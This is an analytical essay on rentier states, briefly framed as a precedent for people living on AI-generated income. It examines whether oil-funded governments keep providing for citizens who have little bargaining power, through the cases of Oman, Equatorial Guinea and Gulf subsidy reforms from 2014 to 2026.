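# Resource-rent states as precedents for prosperity without bargaining power

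## States that live on resource income, and what their citizens can bargain with

Some governments get most of their revenue from selling oil, gas or minerals abroad, and tax their people lightly or not at all. Political scientists call them rentier states. In several of them, citizens have had free schooling and health care, cheap fuel and a fair chance of a government job, while paying almost no tax. In others with similar income, most people have stayed poor. Studies of oil states therefore raise the question of whether a state that does not need its people can still provide for them well, and keep doing so. The same question would apply equally to people who lived on a share of what AI systems earned.

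Provision here means everything the state gives its citizens: cash, public jobs, subsidies, services, housing and rations. It is secure to the extent that it continues when it becomes expensive or when the ruler no longer has a political reason to pay for it. Generous provision can be insecure, and a single year's budget will not show whether it is.

### Resource rent and the rentier state

A resource rent is the income from selling a natural resource above the cost of extracting it, including a normal return on the capital invested. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70. Wages, equipment, transport and an ordinary profit for whoever financed the wells come to $15, and the remaining $55 is rent. If the world price drops to $40 and costs stay the same, the rent drops to $25, so a 43 per cent fall in the price removes 55 per cent of the rent. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab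 World*, draws on Adam Smith's point that high wages and profits help to cause a high price, whereas high rent results from one. A government that relies on rent therefore bears almost all of any change in the market price.

Every economy contains some rent, so Beblawi reserves the word "rentier" for states with four features: rent predominates in the economy, a substantial part of it comes from abroad, only a few people generate it while everyone else distributes or spends it, and the government is its main recipient. The second condition goes back to Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 study of Iran. Beblawi treats it as crucial because a landlord class that lives on domestic rent still needs productive tenants and firms to pay it, while rent from abroad can support a country that has no such productive class. The third condition excludes places that live on tourism, because even if the attraction is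 a natural one, such as a beach, a large part of the population has to staff the hotels.

In the Arab oil exporters of the 1980s, on Beblawi's figures, oil supplied more than 90 per cent of budget revenue and at least 95 per cent of exports, but employed no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force. Iraq still depends heavily on oil. Daoud, in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, puts oil at 90 per cent of Iraqi state income and finds that about 40 per cent of the workforce is on the public payroll, at twice the private wage. He regards that payroll as a blunt way of handing out oil money, since the state gets little productive work in return. In the Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman), taxes bring in less than 5 per cent of GDP, against roughly 25 per cent in advanced economies.

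Daoud also applies the label well beyond oil. Foreign aid, canal tolls, land sales to foreign investors and the dividends of a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned fund that holds assets abroad) can all bring a government money from outside with little domestic labour. If he is right, a government can replace its oil income without coming to depend on its citizens' work or taxes, so diversifying its income does not by itself give them more leverage.

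### Two opposed predictions

Scholars have given two contradictory answers to the question of what a ruler with such an income will do for the population.

Rentier state theorists expect rulers of these states to use benefits to buy political support or acquiescence, a practice usually called co-optation. In Beblawi's account, people who pay virtually no tax demand much less of a say in politics, and the budget becomes a list of things the state promises to hand out. He traces the Gulf version to Kuwait in the early 1950s, where Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim bought land from notable families at prices that had little to do with its market value, to give them a stake in the new state. Qatar and the Emirates took up the practice within a decade or two. Free or very cheap public services followed across the region, along with government jobs for most citizens who wanted them. Beblawi notes that public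 services and private favours arrived together, both as expressions of the ruler's benevolence. This makes the benefits less secure, because receiving one gift gives a person only a weak claim to the next.

Formal modellers, who write a ruler's aims and constraints as equations and solve for his best policy, mostly expect rulers to neglect their citizens. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, start from the fact that people have to cooperate to remove a thieving ruler. Where institutions are weak, he can disrupt that cooperation by setting groups against one another, and then he doesn't need to govern well.

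Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, give the fullest version. Their government has revenue of

R + N·r·f(g)

where R is what they call free resources, such as oil rent or foreign aid, N is the number of taxpayers, r the tax rate, and f(g) what each taxpayer produces, which rises with the supply of public goods g. Out of this the leader pays for the public goods, at a price p per unit, and for private rewards z to each of the W people whose support he cannot do without:

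p·g + W·z

In the model, the leader keeps whatever revenue he doesn't spend. Public goods make people more productive, which raises tax revenue, but some of them, especially freedom of assembly and a free press, also help discontented people organise, which makes a revolt more likely to succeed. A leader who faces a credible revolt can either provide more public goods until people no longer want to rebel, or cut them until people are unable to. Cutting them shrinks the economy and tax revenue, but that loss matters less to a leader who gets most of his revenue from resources.

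The leader's response also depends on the size of his inner circle. In the paper's numerical example, he faces a credible revolt when he has between 39 and 662 essential supporters. He contracts if he has 494 or fewer and expands if he has more, because private rewards for a large circle become too expensive. When the circle is small, free resources make matters worse for everyone outside it. Ordinary people see little of the money, so they have more to gain from a revolt, and the leader has to suppress their means of organising even further.

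This case for neglect is weaker than it first appears, because the "core public goods" in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's tests are free speech, a free press, free assembly and transparent government. The tests don't rule out a ruler who restricts the press while expanding health care. The argument that such rulers neglect welfare needs further premises, which Eibl and Hertog (2023) draw from the modelling literature in *From Rents to Welfare*. Spending on health and schooling normally raises growth and therefore tax revenue, but a ruler with resource rent has less use for that revenue. Educated citizens are also better able to challenge him.

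Eibl and Hertog also find a gap in rentier state theory, which describes generous rulers without explaining in any detail why generosity would be their best choice. They assume that rulers neglect their citizens by default, and propose that a centre-seeking threat can change this. By that they mean an organised movement with a popular following that aims to take over the central government. Welfare can draw support away from such a movement, but it does much less against separatists, who want to leave the state and have little interest in a larger share of what it hands out. A ruler with oil income can pay for both soldiers and clinics, where a poorer one would have to choose. He will also tend to prefer clinics to elections, which would reduce his control over policy. Their cross-country tests support the proposal, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. It implies that whether a resource-rich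 ruler is generous or neglectful depends on who threatens him and how.

### What citizens can withhold

Bargaining power here means the ability to withhold something a ruler needs. The main things citizens might withhold are taxes, labour, military service, votes and public order.

Resource income most directly weakens two sources of citizens' bargaining power, their taxes and their labour. Beblawi repeats the familiar observation that representative government grew out of disputes over taxation, and a ruler who collects no tax cannot be hurt by a refusal to pay it. A strike by clerks whose jobs exist mainly to distribute oil money costs the treasury very little. A strike on the oilfields could be ruinous, but few people work there. In the Gulf, foreign residents without citizenship do much of the other productive work. Beblawi describes them as part of the labour force but not of the society,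 and says the restrictions on them tightened as oil wealth rose between the 1960s and the 1970s. The economy therefore relies heavily on workers who have no political standing, while citizens, who have some, do little of the work it depends on.

Military service remains a stronger source of bargaining power. A rich ruler can pay for troops instead of conscripting them, but he still depends on their obedience, and Eibl and Hertog count defection from the security forces among the main risks of repression. Soldiers can use that dependence for their own benefit, and the money that keeps them loyal may come at the expense of welfare for the rest of the population, as Eibl and Hertog also note.

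Votes give citizens bargaining power only where an election can remove a government or a parliament can block a decree. Oil gives a ruler a reason to want such institutions gone, but it does not determine whether a country has them. Citizens without them can still threaten public order. Eibl and Hertog expect riots and short-lived protests to produce no lasting change in what a state provides, because a ruler can wait them out. They expect a permanent movement that recruits and learns to have a much larger effect. Of the citizens' sources of bargaining power, the threat of disorder is also the easiest for a ruler to weaken in advance, through the restrictions on press and assembly that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe.

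### Promises made under threat

Suppose a crowd outside the palace frightens a ruler into promising pensions and free clinics, and then goes home. The ruler now has the same reasons to save the money as he had before the crowd gathered. The commitment problem is that a ruler need not keep a promise made under threat once the threat has passed. The crowd can foresee this and may refuse to leave in exchange for a promise alone.

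Bueno de Mesquita and Smith summarise a well-known argument by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a rich elite threatened by revolution extends democracy because voters can enforce redistribution in later years, when the danger has passed. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that the argument leaves out a cheaper option, buying off part of the poor. Their objection is especially strong where the ruler has oil money to spend.

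Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that a dictator shares power through institutions, even with his own allies, only as long as they can credibly threaten to rebel. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, a challenger can offer the incumbent's supporters a large reward for changing sides, but he can't commit to keeping them on afterwards. Each has only a W/S chance of a lasting place in the new circle, where W is the number of places and S is the number of people eligible for one. When S is large and W is small, almost no sensible supporter defects, and the incumbent can keep his supporters loyal quite cheaply.

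Eibl and Hertog, by contrast, argue that welfare programmes tend to last once they exist. Families plan around a pension or a subsidised fuel price, and a cut gives previously scattered people a shared grievance and a date on which to act. Existing programmes may therefore recreate some of the threat that first produced them. The argument is plausible, but it relies on people being able to act on the grievance, which a ruler can prevent.

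### A ruler's arithmetic

A calculation with invented figures illustrates how these considerations combine. A ruler receives rent of 100 and cares only about how much of it he can expect to keep. If he provides nothing, he has a 20 per cent chance of losing power, and the rent with it. Provision costs 10 and lowers that chance to 5 per cent.

| Situation | Expects to keep without provision | Expects to keep with provision | Choice |
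|---|---|---|---|
| Rent 100; risks 20% and 5% | 100 × 0.80 = 80 | 90 × 0.95 = 85.5 | Provide |
| Rent 50; risks 20% and 5% | 50 × 0.80 = 40 | 40 × 0.95 = 38 | Cut |
| Rent 100; policing lowers risks to 8% and 3% | 100 × 0.92 = 92 | 90 × 0.97 = 87.3 | Cut |

When the rent halves to 50, the ruler has less to lose but the benefits cost the same, so he drops them. He might well trim them instead, since he would still pay for anything that calmed people equally well and cost less than about 7.9. Better policing leads to the same cut even while the treasury is full, and the damage lasts longer. At the original risks, he provides benefits whenever the rent exceeds about 63, so a recovery in the oil price would restore them. Once the police have lowered the risks, he provides them only if the rent exceeds 194, so even a near doubling of his income would not bring them back.

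The table assumes that withdrawing a benefit is no more dangerous than never having offered it. If Eibl and Hertog are right about established programmes, the table makes cutting them look more attractive than it is. With the rent at 50, a cut is worthwhile only if the risk that follows stays below 24 per cent. The table puts that risk at 20 per cent, so a modest amount of extra anger would be enough to save the programme. In the policed state, the limit is 12.7 per cent and the table's figure is 8 per cent.

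Real rulers have motives that the ruler in this calculation lacks, such as piety, pride and some concern for their subjects, and many have savings that can sustain a budget through several bad years. The calculation still helps distinguish cuts made because revenue fell from cuts made because the ruler lost whatever reason he had to pay, although the two look identical to a person who loses a pension. For any particular country, we therefore need to establish what the state provided, what changed, and who could have resisted the change.

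## Oman and Equatorial Guinea: similar resource income, opposite provision

Eibl and Hertog introduce their argument about threats by comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea, a small state on the coast of Central Africa. Between 1995 and 2014 each had resource rents slightly above $8,000 per person. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when autocrats who would rule for many years took power, Sultan Qaboos in Oman and President Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea.

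In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same period and was still above the sub-Saharan average of 89. Child mortality normally counts deaths before the age of five, while infant mortality counts only those before the first birthday. If the labels are right, the comparison understates the gap, because Equatorial Guinea's figure leaves out deaths between the ages of one and five.

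Timing is a bigger problem. The mortality figures start in 1971 but the income figures start in 1995, and Equatorial Guinea began producing oil on a large scale only in the 1990s, about a generation after Oman. Oman therefore had much longer to spend oil money on clinics, which probably explains some of the gap in 2010. But the late start does not explain well why Equatorial Guinea still provides so little after some three decades of oil, since Oman moved quickly once its government decided to spend.

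### Oman under two sultans

Oil income alone did not give Oman a welfare state. Prospectors found oil in the mid-1960s, when most Omanis were illiterate and the country had almost no infrastructure. Sultan Said, who was determined to stay out of debt, stalled even the few health and education projects he had begun. In 1965 a left-wing nationalist insurgency broke out in Dhofar, the southern region. Three years later the rebels adopted an openly Marxist programme and widened their aim to liberating all of Oman and the neighbouring sheikhdoms, which turned a regional revolt into an attempt to take over the central government. Their main grievance was that Oman remained undeveloped while its oil income grew and its neighbours became visibly better off.

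Said responded much as the formal modellers would predict. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." His 1968 budget allocated 75 per cent of spending to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education.

Others in the regime disagreed with him. His interior minister told the British in 1968 that the country needed to develop much faster, and his son Qaboos complained in private that Said was cut off from the people. Britain, which had a protectorate treaty with Oman and supplied its senior advisers, was also worried. At the end of 1969 the British consul general doubted that Said could survive beyond 1971, and deplored his refusal to build the schools and hospitals that might have won over young Omanis. By then a second revolutionary group was organising in the towns of the Omani mainland. After it attacked the armed forces there in 1970,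 Qaboos and his British backers deposed the sultan in July.

Within days Qaboos had ordered schools, health facilities and water distribution. According to British records, there were 750 pupils in June 1970 and 10,000 by the end of the year. Between 1970 and 1973 the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Total spending more than doubled to 46 million rials by 1971, which was still only 92 per cent of revenue, and rose by another 70 per cent in 1972. Qaboos could fund this without cutting the army's budget. In 1975 the state spent more than 500 million rials, 45 per cent of it on defence and security, so the security budget alone was nearly three times total government spending two years earlier.

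The new sultan, Qaboos, used welfare to draw support away from the rebels. A British dispatch of 1970 reported that the beginnings of civilian government were bringing Dhofaris back to his side and splitting the rebel movement, and in 1975 the ambassador described Qaboos's generosity towards defectors as a continuing political settlement. Eibl and Hertog rely heavily on these diplomatic papers. They accept that the papers may be biased, but argue that diplomats writing in confidence had no reason to exaggerate Qaboos's interest in development, since they had freely criticised his father. This argument is persuasive about what Qaboos wanted but weaker on whether his policy worked, because the officials reporting success served a government that had backed the coup. The army had also grown, and Iranian troops had been in the war since late 1972, so no one can say how much welfare contributed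 to the rebels' defeat by 1976.

Oman's experience also complicates the claim that threats make rulers generous. For two years Said faced a revolt that aimed to take over the central government, and he gave almost nothing. The threat changed what Omanis received only because people close to him were frightened enough to replace him and a foreign power was willing to help. The same thing had happened in Abu Dhabi in 1966, when Sheikh Zayed removed his tight-fisted brother Shakhbut with British support and immediately began a development programme. In both cases the population's welfare depended on a relative of the ruler who judged the danger differently.

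### Equatorial Guinea from the oil boom to 2026

Eibl and Hertog say much less about Equatorial Guinea. Citing Geoffrey Wood's 2004 study of business and politics there, they report that President Obiang's small entourage monopolised the oil wealth and that the state remained barely developed outside the security services. They do not trace the history of the opposition to Obiang or show that he never faced a movement comparable to the one in Oman, so the comparison illustrates their explanation but does not test it.

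More recent figures suggest that provision has improved somewhat but is still very limited. The World Bank's *From Wealth to Inclusion* (2025) reports that nearly half the population is poor by the national poverty line, in one of the richest economies in sub-Saharan Africa. The bank's *Equatorial Guinea* country page, which probably uses a different line, shows poverty rising from 58.1 per cent in 2022 to 61 per cent in 2025. It also reports that 24 per cent of people have no electricity and 32.4 per cent have no piped water, despite heavy spending on infrastructure, and that life expectancy is 60.7 years. The bank's *Equatorial Guinea Economic Update* (2025) notes that health and education outcomes have improved in recent years but still lag behind those of countries with similar incomes.

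Equatorial Guinea spends very little on health care or direct help for the poor. The World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Country Economic Memorandum 2025* puts public health spending at 0.7 per cent of GDP and social assistance at 0.1 per cent, among the lowest shares in the world. Based on 2024 GDP and the population of 1.683 million in the IMF's *Republic of Equatorial Guinea* country profile, those shares come to about $53 a person for health and less than $8 for social assistance. The government's oil and gas revenue in 2024 was about $1,100 a person.

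That revenue is shrinking as the wells age. The IMF's *Republic of Equatorial Guinea Third Review Under the Staff-Monitored Program* (2026) estimates that the economy contracted by 6.4 per cent in 2025 and is now smaller than in 2005. Between 2023 and 2024, oil and gas revenue fell from 27.4 to 21.0 per cent of output outside the oil and gas sector. Capital spending outside the oil sector fell from 9.6 to 5.0 per cent, while day-to-day spending fell only from 16.8 to 16.5 per cent. A government that had provided more to its citizens would have found it harder to shield them from such a fall in revenue.

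Fuel subsidies are the main exception to this pattern of neglect. They cost about 1.1 per cent of GDP in 2024, more than the World Bank's figure for public health spending. The government had promised to raise the pump price by 150 CFA francs a litre in 2025, and had offered taxi operators lower fees and taxes in return for stable fares. One of the country's two taxi drivers' groups said it would raise fares anyway. The government postponed the increase and planned a smaller one of 75 francs by early 2026. Poorer households rely on taxis because they have little other public transport, so the drivers could make the subsidy cut immediately unpopular. Patients have no comparable way to make the government pay for better clinics.

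The government's need for outside finance is another source of pressure. Equatorial Guinea has been trying to qualify for a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) through a staff-monitored programme, an informal arrangement in which IMF staff check whether a government carries out its own plans. The government has met the programme's minimum level of social spending. It has also abolished fares on public school buses. According to the IMF's *Republic of Equatorial Guinea Staff Report for the 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), the government provides free health care to groups including small children, pregnant women and people over 65. Many of the other social programmes reach only narrow groups of the very poor. A law creating a general social protection system was due by the end of 2025, but the senate sent it back with questions, and the target moved to April 2026.

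Equatorial Guinea's government has not given way on disclosing its officials' wealth. A 2021 anticorruption law requires it to publish their asset declarations, and it had promised the IMF for years that it would. In 2025 it told IMF staff that it could not reach a political consensus on doing so, and it later confirmed that the declarations would stay unpublished, preferring to delay its progress towards a loan.

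### The cross-country test

Two countries cannot establish a general rule, so Eibl and Hertog tested their argument on a worldwide sample from 1950 onward. They identified threats using V-Dem, a dataset in which coders rate each country's political conditions, and counted movements that scored at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, which indicates a substantial threat to the regime. They classed left-wing, right-wing and religious movements as centre-seeking; the other threats they studied were separatist. They classed a country as oil-rich if it had consistently received at least $500 per person in oil rents.

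The difficulty is to know what would have happened in a threatened country if the threat had never appeared. Their main method, generalised synthetic control, builds an estimate of that missing history out of countries that had no such movement. For country i in year t, the model is

Y = δ·T + x′β + λ′f + ε

Y is the outcome, such as the secondary enrolment rate, and T switches from 0 to 1 when the movement appears. The measured characteristics x, weighted by β, include GDP per head and urbanisation. The term f stands for trends that many countries share, λ for how closely this country follows each trend, and ε for chance variation. The researchers estimate the shared trends from the unthreatened countries, and λ from the years before the threat. They can then project the outcome forward as though no movement had appeared. If the projection gives 35 per cent enrolment and the real figure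 is 50 per cent, the estimated effect δ is 15 percentage points.

As a check, they used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in threatened countries with the change in other countries over the same years. This method allowed the effect of a threat to vary with oil rent per person, whereas the first method split the sample at $500.

Both methods gave broadly the same answer:

| | Centre-seeking threat | Separatist threat |
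|---|---|---|
| Oil-rich states | More equal access to health care and education; higher secondary enrolment | No consistent improvement |
| Oil-poor states | No consistent improvement | No consistent improvement; some signs of decline |

Over the 15 years after a centre-seeking threat appeared in oil-rich states, secondary enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher than the comparison predicted. Results for primary enrolment were mixed, but Eibl and Hertog give that measure less weight because it covers the fewest cases and because even poor countries often reach nearly full primary enrolment, which leaves little room for an effect. The core results held when they excluded the Middle East and North Africa, so the Gulf monarchies alone do not account for them. The finding on equal access to education was the least stable and lost statistical significance in some versions of the analysis.

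The finding held for left-wing movements but not for the smaller, more varied group of religious and right-wing ones, perhaps because only the left made clear demands for redistribution. It also disappeared when mineral rents or foreign aid replaced oil rents in the analysis, although those sums were much smaller, so any effect would have been harder to detect. Repression increased after every type of threat, in oil-rich and oil-poor states alike, so citizens who gained schools also faced harsher policing.

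Eibl and Hertog acknowledge that threats do not arise at random, because bad public services may create rebels, in which case threatened and unthreatened countries differed from the start. They answer that the two groups were on similar paths before the threats appeared, and that if services had been deteriorating, a later improvement would have been harder to detect. They also concede that they did not test whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat provide less than rulers without oil. The claim that unthreatened oil-rich rulers neglect their people by default therefore rests on the formal models and on examples like Equatorial Guinea.

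### Whether provision outlasts the fear

A welfare programme that wins people away from the rebels also removes the ruler's original reason to pay for it, which is the commitment problem again. Eibl and Hertog argue that established programmes tend to last anyway, and cite Oman as evidence. The left-wing movements there had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government has kept providing generous public services ever since.

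The statistical test adds less support for this than the 15-year effect might suggest. Once a movement had appeared, the researchers counted the country as threatened for the rest of the period, even if the movement collapsed a few years later. The result therefore averages countries whose rulers were still afraid with countries whose rulers no longer had reason to be. Showing that provision outlasts fear would require tracking the second group separately.

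The choice of outcomes also makes provision look more durable than it may be. Schools keep running for years after a government stops building new ones, and parents who can read are likely to send their own children to school, so enrolment can hold up while budgets shrink. A ruler can withdraw fuel subsidies, cash payments or public jobs much faster. The test covers none of these because there are few comparable records across countries.

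That leaves Oman's own history as the best evidence of persistence. It is strong evidence, because the government kept paying for benefits for four decades after the rebels had gone and the need to placate them had ended. But Qaboos ruled for nearly all of that time. He had justified deposing his father by promising to spend the oil money on the people, so openly breaking that promise would have hurt him more than a successor who had never made it. He also had the income to keep the promise for most of his rule, and the government began making cuts after the oil price fell in 2014.

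## Saudi Arabia and its neighbours: benefits cut after the 2014–16 fall in oil prices

Six Gulf monarchies, including Oman, raised domestic fuel prices after 2014. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia had committed more than $100 billion to new welfare for 2011 and 2012. The energy specialist Jim Krane notes in *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East* that the uprisings also delayed energy price increases elsewhere in the region until 2014.

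A barrel of oil sold for more than $110 in mid-2014 and less than $30 in January 2016. At the illustrative production cost of $15 used earlier, the rent on a barrel would have fallen 84 per cent, from $95 to $15. Bahrain, Oman, Saudi Arabia and even Qatar went into deficit, according to Chatham House's *Five takeaways from a decade of energy subsidy reforms in MENA* (2022).

### Saudi Arabia's cuts, from petrol to pay

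At the end of December 2015 the Saudi government raised the domestic prices of petrol, diesel, crude oil and natural gas by an average of 122 per cent. *Energy Subsidy Reform in the Persian Gulf* (Krane and Hung, 2016) reports that businesses bore most of the burden. Electricity prices rose for businesses at every level of use, but only for those households that used a lot. The poorest Saudis already had some protection, because the Ministry of Social Affairs had been paying for their "reasonable" household consumption since 2012. Most energy in the kingdom still sold for well below the international price.

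The increase in water prices was harsher. The average household's price rose by more than 400 per cent, and many people complained on social media. The government sacked the minister of water and electricity, but by April 2016 it had not lowered the price. Some Saudis on Twitter complained that the poor were now paying for arms purchases, foreign wars and royal privilege. Others approved of the reform, including one commentator who argued that most of the subsidy went to the rich. Krane also describes people protesting more cautiously by posting portraits, without text, of the late King Abdullah, whom they associated with help for the poor.

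The government also cut allowances for public employees but later backed down. It restored the allowances in April 2017, according to a Reuters report cited by Young (2018) in *Confronting the Governance Crisis in the Middle East and North Africa*.

The government imposed a second round of increases in January 2018, introducing a value-added tax, initially at 5 per cent, and raising petrol prices by about 80 per cent. This time it arranged compensation in advance through a new scheme, the Citizen's Account, which paid cash to low- and middle-income Saudi households. The scheme paid out 2 billion riyals (about $530 million) in December 2017. In January King Salman also granted every public employee an extra $260 a month, for 2018 only.

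Foreigners, who made up a third of the population, received neither payment. They paid the same higher prices, plus new fees for their dependants and other levies that citizens did not pay. Many left, which further weakened an already slow economy.

Young found few signs of unrest anywhere in the Gulf and calls the muted reaction a puzzle. Foreign workers' restraint is less puzzling, since most need an employer to sponsor their visa and have much to lose by protesting. Saudi citizens' silence is harder to explain, because they had more to lose from the cuts and were better placed to object.

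### The Emirates, Bahrain and Oman

Dubai, one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates, had started earlier. In 2011, still short of money after the financial crisis, it raised electricity prices by 15 per cent for citizens and foreigners alike. It also began charging citizens for heavy water use, which had previously been free without limit. Residents complained when the summer bills arrived, and the ruler retreated three times, each time for citizens only. He lowered electricity prices for poorer households, doubled the free water allowance, and took over the surcharge citizens had been paying for imported gas.

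Most citizens still had to pay the 15 per cent increase. But Krane and Hung report in a footnote that some households were never charged it, including those headed by members of the security services and by important members of tribes or the ruling family. These exemptions went to people whose loyalty a ruler particularly needs, whatever their income.

In August 2015 the UAE's federal government abolished fuel subsidies and let pump prices follow the world market. World prices were falling, so diesel became cheaper when the subsidy ended. Abu Dhabi also raised water and electricity prices, but mostly for foreigners, who afterwards paid $2.85 for 1,000 litres of water while citizens paid 46 cents.

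Bahrain and Oman had smaller reserves and more reason to save money, yet they were more cautious about charging citizens. Bahrain raised the price of transport fuel for everyone, but in March 2016 it exempted citizens from its increases in water and electricity prices. Prices for foreigners were to rise every year until they covered the full cost, around 2019. Oman raised petrol prices by 20 per cent and diesel prices by 10 per cent. It also raised water prices for government offices and businesses, but not for homes. Even so, Omanis picketed the Ministry of Oil and Gas over the petrol increase.

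The size of a government's savings therefore does not explain well how much it asked of its citizens. Recent unrest may explain more. Bahrain and Oman had both faced protests in 2011, and Krane and Hung say the experience made Omani officials wary of antagonising people with higher prices. Bahrain could also get help from its neighbours. When investors sold off its bonds in 2018, richer Gulf states put together a rescue of about $10 billion. A government that expects such help can more easily postpone an unpopular cut, so Bahrain may have exempted its citizens partly because it expected its neighbours' support and partly because it feared its own population.

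### Fixed rights or customary privileges

For decades, many scholars of the Gulf described cheap energy as a right of citizenship and argued that a ruler who withdrew it risked losing the public's acquiescence. The record long supported them. Krane points out that from 1986 to 2004, when oil income was low, none of the six monarchies raised energy prices or brought back the taxes they had abolished during the boom.

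Krane argues that the cuts since 2014 have disproved the strong version of this view. He proposes that the benefits are "customary privileges" (quoted from his research paper in Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds*). A ruler can restrict a privilege to poorer citizens or to a reasonable level of use, or replace it with something else, as long as the total value of what citizens receive stays roughly constant.

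Krane argues that cheap energy drove up demand. Energy consumption in the Middle East grew by almost 6 per cent a year for four decades after 1973, against 2 per cent for the world. Over forty years, those rates multiply consumption about ten times in the region and slightly more than double it worldwide. The state earns little from oil used domestically and cannot export it, so cheap fuel reduces the export income that pays for every other benefit. Krane concludes that leaving the subsidies alone would eventually threaten a regime more than cutting them.

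A ruler might be able to replace fuel subsidies with cash without leaving citizens worse off, as an invented example shows. A household buys 1,000 litres of petrol a year at 20 cents a litre, when the same petrol would sell for 60 cents abroad, so the state forgoes $400. If the state charges the full 60 cents, the household cuts its use to 800 litres. The 200 litres it gives up were worth between 20 and 60 cents each to the household, or about $80 in total. With a cash payment of $360, the household can buy its 800 litres and have $80 left from its old fuel budget, which makes up for the driving it has given up. The payment is $40 less than the subsidy cost the state.

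Dubai's experience suggests that people use a little less electricity and water when prices rise. After the 2011 increase, electricity use fell by an average of 3 per cent per account and water use by 7.2 per cent. Krane and Hung estimate that this saved about $300 million in imported gas for the year.

The exchange also makes the benefit easier for a ruler to take away later, even if a household is fully compensated at first. A fixed petrol price reaches everyone without registration, and anyone who buys fuel notices when it rises. With the $360, officials must budget for the payment and set rules about who qualifies. The government could leave it unchanged while prices rose, or drop the better-off households one group at a time. Young notes that the Saudi authorities set the Citizen's Account only a year ahead, so families could not know whether they would still qualify the following year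 or how much they would receive.

There are several reasons to doubt that the cuts confirm Krane's argument. One is that neither he nor Young adds up everything Saudis lost and received, so we do not know whether total patronage stayed constant. Krane writes that citizens were "largely accepting their losses", which suggests that they were not fully compensated. If so, something else must have helped to keep them quiet.

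Repression is an obvious possible explanation for the calm. Krane reports that most of the affected governments responded to complaints with more repression, and he describes the new arrangement as one that rulers imposed. Young suggests that the wars in Syria, Libya and Yemen had also made people afraid of what might follow a revolt. Compensation, policing and fear of civil war would each predict the same calm, so their effects can't be separated in these cases. The difference matters for how secure the remaining benefits are, because a ruler who can rely on the police has less reason to keep paying for them.

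The cuts were also a mild test of the older view. Foreigners and businesses faced the largest price increases, and most energy remained among the cheapest in the world. Krane and Hung acknowledge this and conclude that the monarchies still defer to their citizens. They quote Muhammad bin Salman, the Saudi prince who announced the reforms, as saying that the king "cannot just wake up and decide to do something". The claim that citizens have a right to every subsidy is clearly wrong, but everything that happened between 2015 and 2018 is compatible with the weaker claim that Gulf rulers cannot take a great deal from their citizens at once without offering something in return.

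Taxation poses a separate problem for rentier theory, which expects taxpayers to demand a say in government. Saudi taxes on goods and services raised SR229.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, slightly more than half as much as oil, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia posts $22.38bn budget deficit in Q3* (2026). Saudis have not gained a national vote on how the government spends this money. This may be partly because shops collect value-added tax with each purchase, so citizens can refuse to pay only by refusing to buy. That gives them much less leverage than landowners would have if a king had to ask them for money.

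### What the restored allowances show

Saudi public employees were certainly better placed than most to defend their benefits, though the reversal of April 2017 does not prove that they could. A pay cut appears on every payslip and falls mainly on citizens, with few foreigners or businesses to share the cost. The state also depends on some of these employees to keep order. Dubai spared the households of its security officers, and a Saudi king would have reason to be similarly careful.

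It is unclear how much of the reversal was due to pressure and how much to choice. By April 2017 oil had recovered to roughly $50 a barrel, so the government could more easily afford to restore the money. No court had ordered it to do so and no parliament had voted for it. The reversal shows that the government was willing to undo a cut within months while trying to reduce its wage bill, but not that employees could have forced it to.

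The payment that followed in 2018 was even less secure, because King Salman granted it by decree for a single year. He could present it as a gift and then let it lapse. Beblawi's observation that Gulf benefits began as expressions of a ruler's benevolence still applies. Young worries that reversing cuts makes later ones harder for citizens to bear. That may help citizens, since each successful complaint gives them a reason to complain again.

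Public pay remains the largest part of Saudi state spending. It came to SR435.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly 40 per cent of all spending and more than ten times the budget's subsidy item. That was only 1 per cent more than a year earlier, while consumer prices were rising by slightly less than 2 per cent. A government can reduce the real value of its payroll this way without announcing a cut that people can demand it reverse.

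### The war of 2026 and the return of subsidies

By early March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Iranian attacks on shipping closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage that tankers use to leave the Gulf, and severe disruption continued into September despite an April ceasefire. Iran also fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates before the ceasefire, according to Emirati defence ministry figures in Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Asks U.S. for a Wartime Financial Lifeline*. Because so much oil could not reach its buyers, the price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, rose to a peak of $114 a barrel in May and was still around $100 in September.

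A government's finances therefore depended on whether it could export by another route. Saudi Arabia had a pipeline to the Red Sea, while Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain relied heavily on the strait. Khaleej Times' *UAE, Oman finances strengthen as high oil prices offset regional conflict impact* (2026) reports estimates from the consultancy Capital Economics of how the six budgets would change from the previous year. Báo Mới's *Vùng Vịnh tăng trợ cấp chi phí sinh hoạt cho người dân* (2026) has the widest comparison of spending on citizens, using figures from AGBI, a Gulf business site. Arab News' *Diversification reshapes Saudi Arabia’s fiscal foundations* (2026) gives the Saudi figure for social benefits.

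| State | Expected change in budget balance, 2026 | Reported change in support |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Improvement | Subsidies down 19%, social benefits up 25% (six months) |
| Oman | Improvement | Electricity and oil-related subsidies up 67% |
| Saudi Arabia | Worse by about 2% of GDP | Subsidies up 49%, social benefits up 8% (nine months) |
| Kuwait | Worse by about 5% of GDP | No overall subsidy figures published |
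| Bahrain | Worse by about 5% of GDP | No overall subsidy figures published |
| Qatar | Worse by up to 10% of GDP | No overall subsidy figures published |

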